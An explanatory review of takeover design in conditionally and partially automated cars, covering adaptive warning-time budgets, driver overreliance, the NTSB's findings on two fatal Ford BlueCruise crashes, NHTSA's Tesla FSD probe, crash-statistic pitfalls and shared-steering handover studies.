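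Three drivers in the early group needed ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. One was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet on the seat, and the other two pressed the buttons wrongly at the first attempt. Pipkorn and colleagues think that with a nine-second warning these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, reports a separate experiment on public roads in which every participant switched off the automation within ten seconds. A budget of about ten seconds therefore seems enough for most alert drivers to get ready, but may leave the slowest no time to deal with a hazard.

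### When a warning comes too early

Huang and Pitts, cited by Liang and colleagues, warn that drivers may mistake very early requests to take over for false alarms, which is dangerous if they then ignore them. At 100 km/h, a request made a minute ahead would come 1.7 kilometres before the boundary. The driver might look up, see an ordinary motorway and decide that the system had made a mistake. The risk is greatest when the driver cannot see the reason for the request.

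This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Huang and Pitts tested only four- and seven-second budgets, so they did not measure how people respond to a very early request. A study of two-stage warnings gives more direct support. Drivers were most satisfied with seven seconds between the two stages, and with nine seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Against this, the Swedish drivers given 18 seconds' warning all took over. A message such as "motorway ends in one kilometre" might also prevent much of the confusion.

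Liang and colleagues combine the benefits and drawbacks in an inverted U. As the time budget grows, takeovers improve up to a peak and then gradually get worse. This relation is qualitative. They drew the curve's shape from the literature and did not fit it to measurements, so it has no numbers on which a carmaker could base a warning.

The downward half of the curve also depends on what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues expect safety to level off with very long budgets, while comfort and efficiency decline. Suppose that going from 10 to 20 seconds leaves a safety score at 90 out of 100 but lowers a comfort score from 80 to 60. If both count equally, the overall score falls from 85 to 75, but if only safety counts, it stays at 90. Liang and colleagues propose finding the curve's actual shape through simulator experiments that score both safety and comfort, with budgets from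 very short to excessively long.

### A formula for the time budget

Instead of looking for one budget that suits everybody, Liang and colleagues propose to build it from two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The system makes a prediction for the individual driver in the current traffic, then adds a buffer of extra time that the designer set in advance. The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre without rushing, and it covers errors in the prediction. If the system predicts three seconds and adds four, the driver gets seven seconds, so she still has two left if she takes five.

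Liang and colleagues estimated a typical buffer by subtracting the takeover time from the recommended budget for tests in the table. For the 2021 test, for example, the buffer was 8 − 2.80 = 5.20 seconds. Across the ten tests that reported takeover times, the average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

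That conclusion goes too far. The six-second figure is an average of other researchers' recommendations, and none of these tests varied the buffer and found that six seconds worked best. Most of the recommendations were the longest budgets the researchers had tried, so the average would probably have been higher if they had tried longer ones. Without the one test that recommended 15 seconds, the average falls to 5.3. The averages of 6.00 and 2.65 also do not show that a driver who needs twice as long to take over needs twice the buffer.

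Li and colleagues ran an experiment comparing buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. According to Liang and colleagues, four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. Drivers also liked this buffer best.

### How an adaptive system would choose

An adaptive time budget changes how early the car warns the driver to take over, but it doesn't change how much of the driving the car does. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, and its map shows that the stretch of motorway where its Level 3 system can operate ends in two kilometres, or 72 seconds.

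1. The system collects information about the traffic and the boundary ahead, and about the driver. The camera shows that she is watching a film on the fixed screen.
2. A model predicts that she will need three seconds to take over.
3. The system adds a buffer of, say, five seconds, which makes a time budget of eight.
4. It issues the request when the car is eight seconds from the boundary, which at this speed is 222 metres.
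5. After the takeover, it checks how smoothly she drove and adjusts the rule for next time.

The system has to keep repeating the first three steps because the driver's state may change. If she picks up her phone, the prediction might rise to four seconds, and the request should then come at 250 metres. If she picks it up when the boundary is only 8.5 seconds away, it is already too late for a nine-second warning. The system would have to make the request at once, and perhaps slow down to gain time.

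Learning from each takeover will be slow. A driver who receives two requests a week provides about 100 examples a year, spread over different roads, traffic and weather. The system would presumably have to start with a rule based on many drivers and gradually adjust it to the individual driver.

### The Delft experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets*, the most detailed study of such a scheme, uses the Delft simulator experiment, in which 57 drivers each made nine takeovers with a fixed budget of seven seconds. In denser traffic, drivers felt more pressed for time, judged the takeover riskier, and braked and steered harder. A harder memory task also made the takeover feel riskier but had no clear effect on braking or steering. Seven seconds was therefore more comfortable in some situations than in others, though nobody crashed.

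The researchers then looked at the buffer, here the part of the seven seconds left when the driver took over. Drivers were most satisfied and least worried, and braked most gently, when the buffer was five to six seconds. The researchers suggest that this range may be the best compromise between safety and comfort, and that a longer buffer would add little.

But every driver had the same seven seconds, so a driver with a buffer of five or six seconds was one who had taken over within two. The result may mean only that quick drivers did well, or that people were quick when the takeover was easy. It does not show that a slow driver would drive like a quick one if given a longer buffer. It also cannot show that the benefit stops at six seconds, because hardly anyone could have had a longer buffer with a budget of seven.

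After each takeover, drivers also used a slider to say how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had been slower wanted a longer budget. The researchers summarised the typical answers as

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took two seconds to take over would thus prefer a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who took six would prefer 11.3. The researchers also derived a simple rule from the same answers. The system adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

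| Predicted takeover time (s) | Buffer (s) | Time budget (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.35 | 8.35 |
| 3.0 | 6.35 | 9.35 |
| 3.1 | 5.30 | 8.40 |
| 6.0 | 5.30 | 11.30 |

Oddly, the rule gives a driver with a predicted reaction time of 3.1 seconds almost a second less warning than one with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds. The researchers give quick drivers a larger buffer because, they suggest, many of them had reacted hastily and wanted more time. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the quickest drivers were the most satisfied and braked most gently.

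*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses data from the same 57 drivers, so it is not a second test. In one chapter, the rule switches between the two buffers at a predicted takeover time of three seconds, but in the concluding chapter it switches at two. For a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds, the budget is 8.85 seconds under one version and 7.80 under the other. A carmaker would have to settle which version is right before adopting the rule.

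To check the rule, the researchers compared its budgets with the ones drivers said they preferred. Its average error was 13% lower than that of a fixed seven-second budget. The gain is modest, and the test was easy because the rule was derived from the same drivers' preferences and most of them had already called seven seconds too short. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might also have done better than seven, but the researchers did not report that comparison. Most importantly, no driver received an adaptively timed warning, so the experiment cannot show whether such warnings lead to safer takeovers.

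### How far ahead the car has to know

For a longer time budget, the car must detect the boundary sooner. Suppose two drivers are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. One is looking up with her hands free. The other is typing on a phone in heavy traffic, and the designer allows her a longer takeover time and a larger buffer.

| | Hands free | Typing on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeover time | 3 s | 6 s |
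| Takeover buffer | 4 s | 6 s |
| Time budget | 7 s | 12 s |
| Distance before the boundary | 194 m | 333 m |

Giving the slower driver the larger buffer follows the view of Liang and colleagues, in their review, that people who need longer to take over usually face a harder task afterwards. Under the Delft rule, she would get the smaller buffer. Only an experiment that varies both parts separately can show which driver should get the larger buffer.

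Both distances exceed the 150 metres at which UNECE requires a system approved for 130 km/h to detect objects. At 100 km/h the car covers 150 metres in 5.4 seconds. The driver with her hands free would have 2.4 seconds left after taking over, and the driver with the phone would reach the boundary before she had begun to steer. Some sensors can detect objects further away than the rule requires, but not round a bend or behind a lorry.

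Warnings this early therefore need maps or traffic reports, which reach further than the car's own sensors. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that vehicles could also warn each other by radio. Each source has gaps. A map does not show a ladder that fell off a van a minute ago, and a radio warning helps only if another vehicle has detected the ladder and can send one.

Liang therefore limits the adaptive scheme to planned takeovers with little urgency, such as the end of a motorway section, roadworks or severe weather ahead. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for adapting the budget. A car that knows about roadworks two kilometres ahead could give every driver 15 seconds without predicting anything. Adapting is worthwhile only if unnecessary warning time does real harm, and the claim that it does is the least tested part of the inverted U.

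The existing rules narrow the scope further. For a planned event, Regulation 157's ten-second wait and the stop that follows must both fit in before the boundary. At a steady 100 km/h followed by braking at 4 metres per second squared, that takes

10 × 27.8 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 374 m

which is more than even the driver with the phone would get from her 12-second budget. Unless the car slows down during the request, an adaptive system could lengthen the warning for a planned event but could rarely shorten it.

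### When the prediction is wrong

Liang stresses that underestimating how long the driver needs to take over has worse consequences than overestimating it. If the system predicts six seconds and the driver needs three, she takes over earlier than necessary and may be mildly annoyed. If it predicts three seconds, adds a four-second buffer, and the driver needs six, she has one second left, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres.

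Even the best Delft model was typically off by about 1.1 seconds. If its errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, the driver would need at least three seconds more than predicted in about 32 of every 10,000 takeovers, and a four-second buffer would leave her with a second or less. The true number is probably higher, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. A car would not have the drivers' own ratings in time, so Liang suggests using signs that a camera can detect instead, such as where the driver is looking and whether she is holding a phone. The accuracy of predictions based on those signs is unknown.

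Designers can allow for this by planning for a slow response instead of the most likely one. If a driver will probably take three seconds but has a one-in-twenty chance of taking more than five, the system could use five in the formula. But the better the system protects against slow responses, the closer it comes to giving everyone the same long warning.

Varying the warning time may also make it harder for a driver to learn how much time she has. After a month of 12-second warnings, she may get used to finishing her sentence before looking up, and then receive a seven-second warning. Liang and colleagues recommend telling drivers that the time budget is an uncertain estimate. A countdown on the display might help, though a driver could take it to mean that she can wait until the end.

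After a crash, the choice of time budget could become a legal question. Liang and colleagues expect that a driver who had too little time could blame the system's design. If she had plenty of time and still responded late, the manufacturer might call her negligent, and she might reply that months of early warnings had taught her not to hurry. Both sides would look to the car's recorder for evidence, but Regulation 157 does not require it to log the system's estimate of the time she would need.

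## Failures that come without a request

A time budget is useful only if the car detects that it is about to need the driver, and a supervised system may not. It may miss a stopped lorry, or detect it without classing it as a hazard, and drive on as if the lane were clear. The dashboard still shows the system as active, and no warning sounds. The driver has to notice the lorry and also realise that the car will not brake for it.

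She may realise this late, because at first a car that is about to brake behaves just like one that is not. Suppose the lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 67 metres, so it has to start within 2.7 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, she has only 1.2 seconds to see whether the car will brake by itself, a wait she would have no reason for if she were driving by hand.

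### Why drivers stop watching

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. The participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied, but they monitored it well when they had no other task. Drivers usually have something else to attend to, even if only their own thoughts.

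*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews research which found that drivers on real roads handled phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with a Level 2 system on than when driving by hand. Drivers also did this more with a manufacturer's newer system, which could steer for longer without a break, than with its older one. The report also cites a survey of owners of three makes, in which the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%.

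The NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. A driver's experience encourages it. If a system misses a serious hazard once in 20,000 miles, a driver who uses it for 5,000 miles a year will go four years between misses on average, and in that time will see it brake correctly for thousands of cars.

Improving the system does not necessarily reduce crashes. Suppose the system misses a hazard once every 20,000 miles and the driver fails to catch one in ten of those misses, so the car crashes once every 200,000 miles. A better system misses hazards half as often, but its driver trusts it more and fails to catch one in four. That car crashes once every 160,000 miles.

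A driver who does look up may still not see the hazard in time. In laboratory tests cited by the NTSB, people could usually recognise an obvious hazard from less than half a second of road video when half the clips contained one. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, they missed 57% of them. In a simulator experiment on manual driving, William Horrey and Christopher Wickens made a hazard appear about 2.5 seconds away just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds and crashed more often.

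### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg suggest that watching the road may not be enough either. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes one in which people supervised an assisted car on a test track, with a hidden driver simulating the automation. They followed another vehicle, which suddenly left the lane to avoid a stationary object. The assisted car gave no warning and did nothing to avoid the object. Only some participants had to keep their hands on the wheel.

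*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), the journal paper on this experiment, reports that 76 people drove for half an hour before meeting either a rubbish bag or a stationary car. About a third of them responded late or not at all, and crashed. All the drivers who crashed had trusted the car to avoid the object, and some of them never put their hands on the wheel. The hands-on-wheel rule made no difference to how many drivers crashed or how soon they steered.

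In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) report that 21 of 76 drivers (28%), apparently the same drivers, crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. A gaze-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive. They saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act.

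Pipkorn's other test-track experiment used an unsupervised system, which let drivers do something else while it drove. The 17 participants met roadworks after driving by hand, after a short automated drive and after a longer one of up to about 15 minutes. The car issued a takeover request shortly before the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed the roadworks. Every driver resumed control and none crashed. They steered round the roadworks much as they had when driving by hand.

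A later experiment makes a fairer comparison, because roadworks are not the same hazard as a bag in the lane. According to Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, no drivers crashed when an automated car issued a request before the same kind of event in which some supervising drivers had crashed. This appears to be the experiment with warnings of 9 and 18 seconds, in which all 33 drivers avoided the balloon car. Luck is unlikely to explain the result, because if their true crash risk had been 28%, the chance of no crashes among 33 people would have been about 1 in 40,000.

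It is harder to say which difference between the experiments mattered. The request alerted drivers that they had to take over, but it also meant that they were already driving by hand when the obstacle appeared, so they could not wait for the automation to respond. The results therefore support giving drivers an unmistakable signal before a hazard appears, but they do not show that a driver who has been reading is safer than one who has been watching the road.

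They also don't offer an easy remedy for Level 2. The experimenters knew where the obstacle was, so they could time the request to come first, but a supervised system may not know this. Pipkorn also cautions that holding the wheel might still help in other kinds of conflict, or with distracted drivers.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show the same failure on public roads. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, adopted its final report on 31 March 2026.

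| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.48 pm | 3.16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in roadworks |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota |
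| Longest possible view of the obstacle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Last known distraction alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitoring system's verdict in the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |

In both cases, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicle. The San Antonio driver had owned his car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and showed no signs of intoxication. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

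#### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors might misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and that braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but it needed high confidence from the radar and camera together to brake. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five. The car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded. Ford said it would not expect this generation of sensors to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle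 at night at such speeds.

The cars had therefore probably reached a known limit of the design rather than malfunctioned. A driver could not see this limit and had little chance of learning about it through use.

#### What the monitoring missed

The San Antonio driver's eyes moved between the screen and the road in the last five seconds as follows.

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
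| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second. Ford's system gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road, which is also the minimum in the UN rules, reset the timer. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP asks for an alert when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds in a 30-second period, and requires two seconds of looking at the road to reset the count. Such a rule would have detected this pattern, but it might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received two alerts in the last half-minute and had gone back to the screen after each.

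In Philadelphia the camera recorded the driver facing forwards with her eyes open. A single image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently classed him as looking at the windscreen, because the camera is on the steering column and could not capture what was between the wheel and the windscreen.

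#### How much to blame on the automation

The NTSB names each driver's failure to respond as the main element of the probable cause, and links it to overreliance on BlueCruise. The evidence for that link is stronger in the San Antonio crash. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and was travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit. She might have hit the Hyundai even without automation. In San Antonio, the Honda's driver was also heavily intoxicated, which may be why he had stopped in a traffic lane, but that does not explain why the Ford's driver failed to see him.

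BlueCruise made the speeding easier. A separate Ford feature can adjust the cruising speed to the limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise, and they could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver could have seen the Hyundai for nearly eight seconds instead of five, and the emergency brakes would have been more likely to work.

NTSB made six new recommendations:

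- **The Department of Transportation** should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what each system can detect.
- **NHTSA** should require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.
- **NHTSA** should require cars with Level 2 systems to record whether the system was available and in use, what alerts it gave and any faults.
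- **NHTSA** should require those cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes.
- **Ford** should improve its driver monitoring in the same ways in new vehicles.
- **Ford** should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far over the speed limit the car can cruise.

Ford replied publicly that its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle", according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. This accurately describes Level 2, but it does not address the finding that the car rated two inattentive drivers as attentive.

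With better emergency braking, less would depend on the driver. A US standard will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car braking from 74 mph, at the same distance from the obstacle as a car that just meets the 62 mph requirement, would hit it at about 39 mph. In one study, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

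### When the car does not know that it cannot see

The Fords failed to identify particular vehicles. NHTSA is investigating a broader failure in Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. When glare, dust or fog impairs the cameras, the car may not detect that its view has worsened. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021 and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was degraded and warn the driver.

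NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage on 18 March, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA was examining whether six more crashes were related.

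The case is now an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA writes that, by Tesla's assessment, a later update to the detection software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Newsday made the much stronger claim that the update would have prevented those three, which would still leave six crashes.

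In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA focuses on what drivers knew, and observes that they may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what testing Tesla did beforehand. Drivers can easily miss a silent message, but restoring the chime would help only when the software detects the problem early enough, and in these crashes it often did not.

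The regulator also asks how Tesla has tried to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether doing so made the system miss more real cases. Ford described the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards for stationary vehicles.

The letter lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each matches what the system can do. One Tesla post says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who believes either statement has less reason to take over when fog hides the road.

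Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. NHTSA has not announced a defect finding or a recall over the alleged failure.

### What crash statistics show

Individual crashes show how partial automation can fail, but not whether it makes driving safer overall. In a 2024 study that NTSB summarises, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, some with Level 2 systems and others with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After allowing for factors such as headlight quality, the Institute found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate, and concluded that Level 2 was mainly a convenience.

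This is fairly good evidence against a large safety benefit from those systems. It is weaker evidence about what happens while they are on, because the comparison covers all of each car's driving. Suppose drivers use Level 2 for 15% of their mileage and it cuts their crash risk by a fifth during that time. If the risk per mile is otherwise the same everywhere, their total crash rate falls by only 3%, which would be hard to detect, as would a rise of the same size. The systems in the study are also several generations old.

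The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger, and manufacturers often sell it in the same package as Level 2. A claim that a package reduces crashes may therefore be true because of the emergency braking, even if the automatic steering adds nothing.

#### Federal crash reports

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds beforehand. The crash must have involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle being towed away. NTSB counted the reports up to December 2025.

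| Manufacturer | Reports |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 (about 85% of the total) |
| Next highest | 99 |
| Third highest | 60 |
| Eight others | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine others | Fewer than 10 each |

Manufacturers can report only the crashes they hear about, so these figures don't show that Teslas crash more often. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

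The difference in reporting could even reverse a ranking of companies by crash rate. Suppose one company's drivers cover two billion miles with Level 2 on and have 1,000 crashes, all of which the company reports. A second company's drivers cover 100 million miles and have 100 crashes, but the company learns of only 20 and reports those. Based on the reports, the first company has 0.5 crashes per million miles and the second has 0.2, but the second company's true rate is 1.0.

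Tesla's figures are probably incomplete too. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility for part of the period. The 30-second rule can also inflate the crash count by including crashes in which the system played no part and the driver had switched it off 20 seconds earlier.

Even when a crash is reported, investigators may learn little about what the automation did. US rules do not require a car's crash recorder to store whether a Level 2 system was on, what it had detected or whether it had warned the driver. In the San Antonio crash, the module meant to hold much of this information recorded nothing. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool to read the driver-monitoring data. EU rules already require recorders to capture the state of safety systems, including automatic steering, for the 30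 seconds before a crash.

The public sees less of the federal records than the regulator does because parts are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that these redactions make it hard to learn what happened. A record that Autopilot or FSD was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

#### Manufacturers' claims

Tesla's safety report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash for about every 6.4 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology, compared with one for about every million miles in Teslas driven without it and one for about every 700,000 miles for all US vehicles. These groups are not alike. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The national figure covers older cars without emergency braking, and includes police-reported crashes too minor to meet Tesla's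 own definition, which depends largely on airbags or similar restraints deploying.

Road type alone can produce a large gap between the crash rates of automated and manual driving. Suppose that cars crash once every two million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and that automation has no effect on safety. If drivers do 95% of their automated miles on motorways but only 30% of their manual miles, the crash rates are as follows.

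| | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575 | 1.74 million |
| Manual | 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.55 | 645,000 |

The automated miles look 2.7 times as safe, although the system has not made them any safer. This explains only part of Tesla's gap. Some of the rest may be a real benefit, but Tesla's published averages cannot show how much. A fair comparison would match roads, weather, types of car and drivers, and count the same kinds of crash.

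General Motors said in October 2025 that drivers had covered about 700 million miles with its hands-free system, Super Cruise, without a reported crash attributed to the technology. The claim has no comparison group, and it depends on how crashes are attributed. Because a Level 2 driver is always responsible, a company could blame a crash like the one in San Antonio entirely on the driver.

The most obvious missing figure is how far people drive with each system on. In 2017, NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report it along with their crashes. NHTSA did not, and NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 as superseded, although none of the new recommendations covers mileage. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of its cars in each driving mode since July 2024. NHTSA could then calculate crash rates for one manufacturer, but Tesla can ask it to keep the figures confidential.

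## Designs that soften or avoid the handover

Driver monitoring and longer warnings prepare the driver for a handover, but the handover is still abrupt. Some designs make it more gradual or explain it better, and others try to keep the driver in practice. Two carmakers have stopped offering new cars that let the driver read until a takeover request sounds.

### Sharing the steering during the transfer

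In most takeover experiments, the system stops steering the instant the driver takes over. This can unsettle the car even if the driver is ready. In a bend, the tyres push the steering wheel back towards the centre while the system's motor holds it in place. *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* (Sonoda, Wada and Okada, 2021) explains that the wheel loses its balance if the motor's force suddenly disappears. *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode* (Saito, Wada and Sonoda, 2018) warns that steering may be unstable after a transfer even when drivers are watching the road.

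With shared steering, the driver and the system both turn the wheel for a few seconds. Their twisting forces, or torques, add together while the system's share fades:

total torque = driver's torque + (system's share × system's full torque)

system's share = 1 − (time since the transfer began ÷ length of the transfer)

Suppose it takes 3 newton-metres to hold the wheel in a bend, and the transfer lasts five seconds.

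| Seconds since the transfer began | System's share | System supplies | Driver must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 Nm | 0 Nm |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 Nm | 0.6 Nm |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 Nm | 1.5 Nm |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 Nm | 2.4 Nm |
| 5 | 0 | 0 Nm | 3.0 Nm |

With an abrupt switch, she would have to supply all 3 newton-metres at once.

The fade need not be linear. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi simulated six transfer patterns during lane changes at 120 km/h in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025). The weights in these patterns set how much priority the driver and the system each give to staying on course, not how much torque each applies. The abrupt switch produced the largest errors, and an adaptive pattern that gave the system more weight whenever the car strayed from its path produced the smallest. As published, though, the adaptive formula never gives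 the driver more than half the weight during the transfer, so the driver's share still jumps at the end. The simulated drivers were also mathematical models based on how ten people steered, so the simulations did not capture how a startled driver might react.

#### Tests with people

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) compared shared steering with an abrupt switch in a moving simulator. Thirty people played a game on a touch screen until a takeover request gave them five or seven seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle. Across 600 takeovers, drivers with shared steering kept a steadier path and changed lanes with less sideways force. But they passed closer to the vehicle and struggled against the wheel more when they had only five seconds.

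The guidance was part of the problem because it always planned a four-second lane change. A driver who began to steer two seconds into a five-second warning had three seconds left, so the system was still guiding her into the next lane when she reached the obstacle.

Four drivers collided after an abrupt switch and one collided while using shared steering. This difference is weak evidence for comparing the two methods, because they were identical until the driver intervened, and these five drivers had not reacted in time. A logging error also gave drivers five seconds to react instead of seven in 45 of the abrupt-switch trials.

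Guidance made a much bigger difference in a harder test by Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*. Boxes fell onto the road 100 metres, or about 4.5 seconds, ahead of a simulated car travelling at 80 km/h. In half the trials, a light force on the steering wheel guided the driver round them. The table shows how many of the 23 participants hit the boxes.

| What they were doing beforehand | Without guidance | With guidance |
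|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 15 | 9 |
| Naming colours on a phone | 20 | 6 |
| Picking screws out of a bag | 18 | 9 |
| Typing a text backwards on a phone | 15 | 4 |

The guidance did not generally make drivers react sooner, so it must have helped mainly with the manoeuvre. But the size of the benefit may not carry over to real roads. Without guidance, most participants crashed even when they had no other task, which suggests the simulated obstacle was unusually hard to avoid.

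Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, tested 26 people in a real car at 36 km/h. The system guided the wheel firmly at first and made only slight corrections once the driver was steering well. Drivers reached stable steering about 4.4 seconds after the request to take over, compared with about 8 seconds when the system's torque faded at a fixed rate. The way the help fades therefore matters, but the experiment didn't include an abrupt switch or an emergency.

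Speed control can also pass to the driver gradually. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) covers cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which cars exchange data so they can follow one another closely. In its simulations, steadily shifting authority to the driver made the takeover smoother. But once the driver had 32.7% of the authority or more, the system could no longer guarantee that speed changes would not grow along the line of cars.

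The main objection to shared steering is that the system needs a suitable path to follow. In both obstacle experiments it had one, but a car with a path round an obstacle could steer round it without the driver. If the lane lines have disappeared or the sensors have failed, the guidance may push the driver the wrong way. Shared steering is therefore most useful at boundaries where the system can still steer well, such as the end of an approved stretch of motorway.

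### Handing back control in steps

A stepwise transfer returns control to the driver one part at a time. The driver might steer with strong lane-keeping help for several seconds, then steer alone, while the car still controls its speed.

Maggi (2022), in *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority*, tested several versions of the handover with 16 people in a desktop simulator. Participants did a visual search task for about five minutes, then took over the steering either when the system asked or when they had finished the task. Steering help lasted 2, 7 or 15 seconds, and the speed control stayed on throughout.

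Strong steering assistance worked best in the first five seconds after a takeover request, when drivers were not yet fully engaged in steering. Drivers who had started the transfer themselves tended to steer against it, using about 46% more effort than drivers responding to a request, and it could make them less comfortable. A car should therefore assist drivers after a takeover request but avoid interfering when they start the transfer themselves.

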